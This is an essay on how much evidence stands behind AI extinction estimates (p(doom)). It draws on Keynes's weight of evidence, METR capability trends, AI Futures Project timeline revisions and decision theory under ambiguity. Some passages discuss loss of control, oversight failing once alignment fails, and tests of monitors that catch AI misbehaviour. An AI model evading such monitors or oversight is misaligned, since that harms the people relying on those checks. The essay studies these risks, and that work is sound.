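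P(doom) = P(not-*T*) × P(not-*C* | not-*T*) × P(not-*A* | not-*T*, not-*C*) × P(not-*O* | not-*T*, not-*C*, not-*A*).

Someone who knows nothing about any of them might give each a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how little evidence supports that figure. There may be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If we add one unknown layer and give it a 50% chance too, p(doom) halves to 3.125%. If we add four unknown layers instead, each with a 50% chance, it falls to 0.39%, which nearly matches the superforecasters' median by coincidence. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving p(doom) a number or a range unless we assume we know what the unknown layers are.

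The estimate can also go up. Grossi points out that many methods of oversight would use AI, and would fail if alignment had failed. If half of the chance of successful oversight came from such methods, oversight would have only a 25% chance of succeeding once alignment had failed, and p(doom) would be 9.4%. So with the same ignorance, we can get estimates from 0.39% to 9.4%, depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

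Grossi cites a 1937 article by Keynes and the economist Frank Knight for the distinction between risk, where we know the odds, and uncertainty, where we don't. He does not use Keynes's chapter on weight. Still, the alternative "oversight works" in his example divides easily into narrower ones, which illustrates why Keynes restricted the Principle of Indifference to alternatives that don't divide further.

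Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, is more hopeful. He argues that listing survival stories gives an upper bound on p(doom), because any omitted story would lower it. The traditional method of estimating a route to catastrophe gives a lower bound, because it leaves out other routes. Using both methods would narrow the range. But the bounds hold only if the probabilities used to calculate them are sound. Grossi's figure of 9.4% exceeds the supposed upper bound of 6.25%, even though it adds no routes to catastrophe.

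### Trends in ability

Evidence about what AI can do is much better. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR has measured the growth of time horizons repeatedly. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days using a revised set of tasks, and at 165 days using the old set. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was rapid and getting harder to measure.

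The trend in AI time horizons can be fairly secure even though the individual measurements are rough. METR (2026) explained in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that a time horizon could often be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. But when time horizons double every 131 days, such an error shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only 131 days.

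A harder problem is that a tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

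Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones. Milestones arrive often enough for forecasters to build a track record, so past success at predicting them is evidence of skill at predicting the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with a 96% forecast on the website Metaculus that AI will match human intelligence before 2040, because the question defines this by performance in graduate exams. But they think passing exams is little evidence of how AI will affect the world.

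Milestone forecasts can still go wrong quickly. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Most of this evidence concerns work that a computer can check. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

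### From trends to dates

Keynes attached weight to an argument from evidence to a conclusion, so the same evidence can lend a lot of weight to one conclusion and little to another. Measurements of how long a software task AI can complete bear more closely on how long a task it will manage next spring than on when it will transform the world, because someone has to decide how long a task would be enough for that transformation.

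In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, added a note to its timelines forecast saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment because there was not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The group's 2026 updates show how judgment affects the forecast. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because measured progress was faster. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was using,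 that change alone brings the date forward by about six months on a simple exponential trend. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to the milestone, and had started using other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

Three months later they changed their forecasts again in response to a single report. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expected AI to be able to replace a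 company's human researchers in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50%.

A forecast that moves this far on one report was not very resilient, although it is reasonable to change one's mind after a surprise. Several methods support the new forecast, and most of them point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. However, these methods are not independent. Several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own account of how much AI helps its staff, so an error in either source would affect every method that uses it.

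METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In Keynes's terms, METR's staff and their readers may hold the same conclusion with different weight behind it, because the readers have METR's word in place of much of the evidence.

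The report also supports some conclusions more strongly than others. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubling in speed is evidence that a shortage of computing power isn't yet preventing extra AI labour from helping, but it doesn't rule out such a shortage later.

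### Loss of control

The gap between evidence and conclusion is widest for estimates of extinction risk. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR was aiming to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term risk from loss of control across the industry. To do this, it was developing ways to predict dangerous abilities and to measure how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour by AI. Its 2026 assessment of Anthropic addresses the narrower question of how much AI speeds up research at one company.

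Of the four survival stories, METR's measurements of ability and speed bear mainly on the technical plateau. If they made us certain that no plateau will save us, but we still had no idea about the other three stories, P(doom) would rise from 6.25% to 12.5%. The three remaining factors of 0.5 would still come from the principle of indifference.

Tests of monitors are less direct evidence about oversight than they may seem. If one of today's monitors missed 5% of the harmful actions in a test, we still would not know whether a far more capable system would be as easy to catch, whether people could recover from the actions the monitor missed, or whether a failure to recover would mean extinction or a lesser disaster.

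## Whether thin evidence makes a probability unfit for decisions

Suppose the critics are right and very little evidence lies behind anyone's p(doom). It takes a further argument to show that governments should ignore the number. Narayanan and Kapoor offer one in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which we can lay out in four steps:

1. A p(doom) rests on little evidence.
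2. People who hear the number assume that it is well founded.
3. A government that imposes costly measures owes people reasons that they cannot reasonably reject.
4. So a p(doom) should not guide public policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of restricting the open release of AI models. They doubt that a government could persuade the people and companies who benefit from open models to accept the loss because of a speculative risk. Their conclusion applies only to public policy. They think forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing.

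### Saying how little is behind a number

People tend to trust exact figures. In *Replace conventional certitude with strategic communication of uncertainty*, Hullman (2022) criticizes US agencies for publishing such figures without indicating how uncertain they are, which the economist Charles Manski named "conventional certitude". For example, the Census Bureau put the US population at 332,574,351, although no one can count a whole population that precisely.

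Another problem with p(doom) estimates is that people disagree about what counts as high. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because hers was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, thinks people who are unsure of an estimate should still state it precisely, and also say how much they expect it to change with more thought. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 should say "0.37" and add, for example, that an hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of 2. (For the expected movements to cancel out, halving to 0.185 has to be twice as likely as doubling to 0.74.) If they say "fairly unlikely" instead, listeners learn less about the estimate and nothing about how firm it is. Lewis does not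 cite Keynes for this proposal, but it is a way of reporting weight alongside probability.

Lewis also cites research in which even mediocre forecasters scored worse when researchers rounded their forecasts to one of seven values. Rounding to the nearest 10% detectably worsened only superforecasters' scores, though Lewis suspects that it harms everyone's a little. But those forecasters could check their answers against events, so their results are weak evidence that the second digit of a p(doom) carries any information.

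One objection is that precise figures suggest expertise. A commenter on Lewis's post imagined telling a man in a pub that the chance of famine in Sudan is 12.4%. The man would assume that the speaker knew a lot about Sudan, and might trust the figure over a vaguer one from someone who did. Lewis replied that saying "roughly 12%" might help, and granted that a rounder figure will sometimes convey the speaker's view better to a particular listener. Stating the resilience also helps only if people repeat it along with the number, and headlines will usually leave it out.

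A probability based on thin evidence risks misleading the public. But a policymaker who knows the evidence is thin is not misled, and can ask Lohn's two further questions about the strength of the evidence on each side. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask forecasters to explain their process and the evidence they considered.

### Numbers for events that happen once

Some people object more fundamentally that a probability makes no sense for an event that can happen only once. Scott Alexander disagrees in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Suppose Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. Nobody can rerun the presidency to check, but events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used its numbers would do better in the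 long run than one who guessed. Alexander therefore sees no reason to deny that 17% is the chance of impeachment. He adds that anyone who dislikes the word "probability" here can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

Alexander also makes Keynes's point that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of knowledge. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes somebody has labelled "heads" and "tails". Keynes thought this difference called for a second concept, the weight of evidence, while Alexander thinks that anyone who wants to know how much thought went into a number can simply ask.

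He accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment. But he also claims that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, which seems wrong. By the same reasoning, that person should also give 50% to "AI makes everyone rich" and 50% to "AI changes very little". These three outcomes exclude one another, yet their probabilities would add up to 150%. Keynes restricted the Principle of Indifference to avoid such results.

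Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that single events can have probabilities. They call their objection empirical: forecasts of AI extinction are currently unreliable and lack justification, though in theory that could change. This seems to me the stronger version of the objection. We trust Samotsvety's 17% forecast because of their record on similar questions, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

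### Which way thin evidence points

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that "we should take the plunge". Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that total uncertainty does not imply that things will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the lack of past cases would reassure nobody. Past cases can also support almost any answer about AI. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

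This agrees with Keynes's rule that a claim and its negation have equal weight. It also means that a government relies on a judgment of the risk whether or not it acts on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high, and how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure that restricting AI would increase the risk.

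Narayanan and Kapoor's defence is that the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to argue for restricting freedom. If anyone argued for restrictions because the risk was low, they would want to examine low estimates just as closely. But this is a principle about state power, and someone could accept everything they say about the evidence and still reject the principle. People who live near a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses don't usually have to prove that an accident is likely before they can ask for safeguards. Those who fear AI may similarly think that its developers are the ones imposing a risk on others.

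Demanding reasons that others cannot reject also differs from demanding more evidence. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* separates an estimate's resilience from its "legibility", which is roughly how much effort an audience would need to understand its justification. Someone who has used a coin-flipping app for years may know that it is fair, while a stranger would have to trust them. METR's staff likewise saw evidence about Anthropic that the public cannot see. A forecast based on that evidence could have considerable weight and still be hard to justify to the people a policy would burden.

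### How far a 1% chance can take us

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that it takes very little to justify concern about AI. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, whose subtitle is *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, argues roughly as follows:

- Humanity will build superintelligent AI sooner or later, and we should allow at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years.
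- We cannot be confident that humanity would long survive it, and even slower progress could gradually disempower us.
- We should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count as one.
- So AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not a p(doom), and Chappell leaves open which precautions to take. A commenter replied that the chance in any one decade is far below 1%, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress. The first premise has become easier to accept since then, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human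 researchers in 2027.

Another philosopher, David Thorstad, had objected to a similar style of argument two weeks earlier. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls it the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone makes a striking claim and, instead of giving evidence, insists that it deserves at least some modest probability, then relies on the enormous stakes to make that probability matter. He was criticizing an earlier post by Chappell, *Rule high stakes in, not out*, which held that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, unless some opposite possibility cancels it out. They were arguing about the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. If that is true, surviving this century could secure an immensely long future.

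Thorstad objects that anyone can invent high-stakes claims. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. That would be terrible, but he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the distant future must have low probabilities because they exclude one another, and at most a hundred incompatible claims can have a probability of 1% each. An argument's probability also falls with each doubtful premise it needs. If each of three premises has a 1% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

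Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works and had used his numbers as illustrations. He also argued that Thorstad had only called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" in his published paper, whereas the case for high stakes fails only if the hypothesis has a negligible probability. Chappell had said in the original post that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they think that is warranted. He finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols.

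Neither of them discusses weight, but we can use the concept to interpret their dispute. A lack of evidence neither makes a probability negligible nor raises it to 1%. The basic argument is less vulnerable to Thorstad's objection than the earlier post, because it needs no claim about the next million years and covers many ways in which humanity might fail to survive. However, we can't tell from it how much to spend. For example, if a catastrophe would cost us 100, we should not pay 10 to remove a 1% chance of it.

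### Whether to learn more first

That last judgment uses *expected utility*. For each option, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the option with the highest total. Weight does not enter the calculation, so if the researcher and the dinner guest both say 10% and have to act now, they should make the same choice. But weight can affect whether they should act now or learn more first.

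Suppose a catastrophe has a probability *p* of 0.08 and would cost 100. Protection costs 10 and works completely. The expected cost without protection is 8, which is less than 10, so we should not buy protection. It becomes worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.10. The table shows what we could gain by doing a study before we decide.

| Value of *p* after the study | Expected cost if we study first | Most we should pay for the study |
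|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.07 or 0.09, with equal chance | (7 + 9)/2 = 8 | 0 |
| 0.01 or 0.15, with equal chance | (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 | 2.5 |

The study is worth nothing if it cannot move *p*, or if it can move *p* only to 0.07 or 0.09, since we would go without protection at either value. In the last row, we go without protection at 0.01 and buy it at 0.15, so the expected cost falls from 8 to 5.5. Low resilience therefore makes a study valuable only if the new estimate might change what we do.

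I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who will act on it, and raises it only if some result would change their choice. This is because someone who looks at the evidence first can pick the best action for each possible result, instead of one action for all of them. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge", apparently as an answer to Keynes. The theorem suggests a solution to Keynes's stopping problem, which is to stop when more evidence would cost more than we expect it to save.

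To apply this solution, we have to estimate how far a study might move *p*, and that estimate may itself rest on little evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that little could change anyone's p(doom). If they are right, trying to refine it would be of little use. Lewis says that if further study is impossible or leaves us just as uncertain, we should act on our best estimate, without rounding it. Rounding would matter in this example, because 0.08 rounded to the nearest tenth is 0.1, the probability at which protection breaks even.

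The study is worth less if the catastrophe may come before it ends. Suppose a fifth of the danger falls in that period and we go unprotected until we have the results. If the study is going to give 0.15, we face a 3% chance of losing 100 while we wait, and pay 10 for protection if we get through. The expected cost is then 12.7 instead of 10. Averaging it with the cost of 1 in the other case gives 6.85, so the study is worth only 1.15. If more than about 37% of the danger falls before the results arrive, the study is worth nothing, because too little danger remains afterwards to justify paying for protection.

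Waiting can be worse than acting at once. Suppose *p* is 0.12, which makes protection worth buying for 10, and a study would move *p* to 0.01 or 0.23 with equal chance. If there is no danger during the study, waiting for its result reduces the expected cost from 10 to 5.5. If half the danger comes during the study, waiting raises the expected cost to about 10.7, so we should buy protection now.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that such calculations are hard to apply to AI. In the example, *p* is the probability of catastrophe without protection, which is easy to define for an asteroid. It is unclear what "without protection" would mean for AI, because AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Someone may have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to respond strongly, and treating that low figure as a reason not to respond would be a mistake.

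### Giving ambiguity a role of its own

Some people think that thin evidence should affect a decision even when there is no chance to learn more. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns much like the ones Keynes had used. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. When offered $100 for drawing a red ball, many people prefer to draw from the urn with the known proportion, and they still prefer it when the $100 is for drawing a black ball.

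No single set of credences can justify both preferences. The first implies that red has a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Ellsberg said these people were avoiding *ambiguity*, which is close to what Keynes meant by low weight.

One decision rule that permits such choices uses a range of probabilities. We calculate each option's expected result for every probability in the range, then choose the option whose worst expected result is best. If the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 0 to 1, its worst expected prize is $0, compared with $50 for the known urn. Now suppose the evidence about the catastrophe supports any *p* from 0.01 to 0.15 and we cannot study it further. Without protection, the worst expected loss is 15, so under this rule we should pay 10 for protection,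 although someone with a credence of 0.08 should not.

The main objection is that people who follow such rules can give up a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga presses it in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to say how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems natural. But suppose someone with that range can take either or both of two bets, offered one after the other:

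- Lose $10 if the next object is toothpaste, and win $15 if it isn't.
- Win $15 if the next object is toothpaste, and lose $10 if it isn't.

Together, the bets pay $5 whatever comes out of the bag. But if the person applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately, they refuse both. The first has an expected loss of $5 if the probability of toothpaste is 80%, and the second has an expected loss of $7.50 if that probability is 10%. A defender of the rule can reply that someone who knows both bets are coming should judge them as a pair. That works for two bets about a bag, but it is much harder to say which decisions about AI we should judge together.

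The rule can also lead us to avoid free evidence. Suppose *p* is exactly 0.08 and we know that a clue, whatever it turns out to be, will leave us with the range from 0.01 to 0.15. Without the clue, we would go unprotected at an expected cost of 8. With it, we would pay 10 for protection, so we would pay up to 2 beforehand to avoid hearing it. Good's theorem shows that this can't happen to anyone who uses a single credence and updates it in the standard way.

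Even people who accept the rule can disagree about AI, because they may fear different errors. The example assumed that the loss from protection is known. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that drastic interventions could make things much worse. If the expected loss from restricting AI could be anywhere from 5 to 30, the worst case is 30 with restrictions and 15 without them, so the rule no longer favours protection and instead favours refusing restrictions.

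Keynes's 1921 coefficient for discounting goods when the evidence is thin has a similar problem, because the result depends on whether we apply it to catastrophe or to survival. Suppose the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is 0.08 and the weight of evidence is 1/4. If we apply the coefficient to the catastrophe, a loss of 100 counts for less than 2, and paying 10 to prevent it looks wasteful. If we apply it to survival, a good of 100 counts for only about 34, and paying 10 to make survival certain looks worthwhile.

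Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences against harm from AI in general. They call this "resilience", meaning the resilience of a society, not of a credence. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that governments must either invest heavily in it or end up taking extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. Such defences could help whether the risk is high or low, so governments can agree on them without agreeing on a p(doom). But whether they would be enough still depends on how large the risk is.
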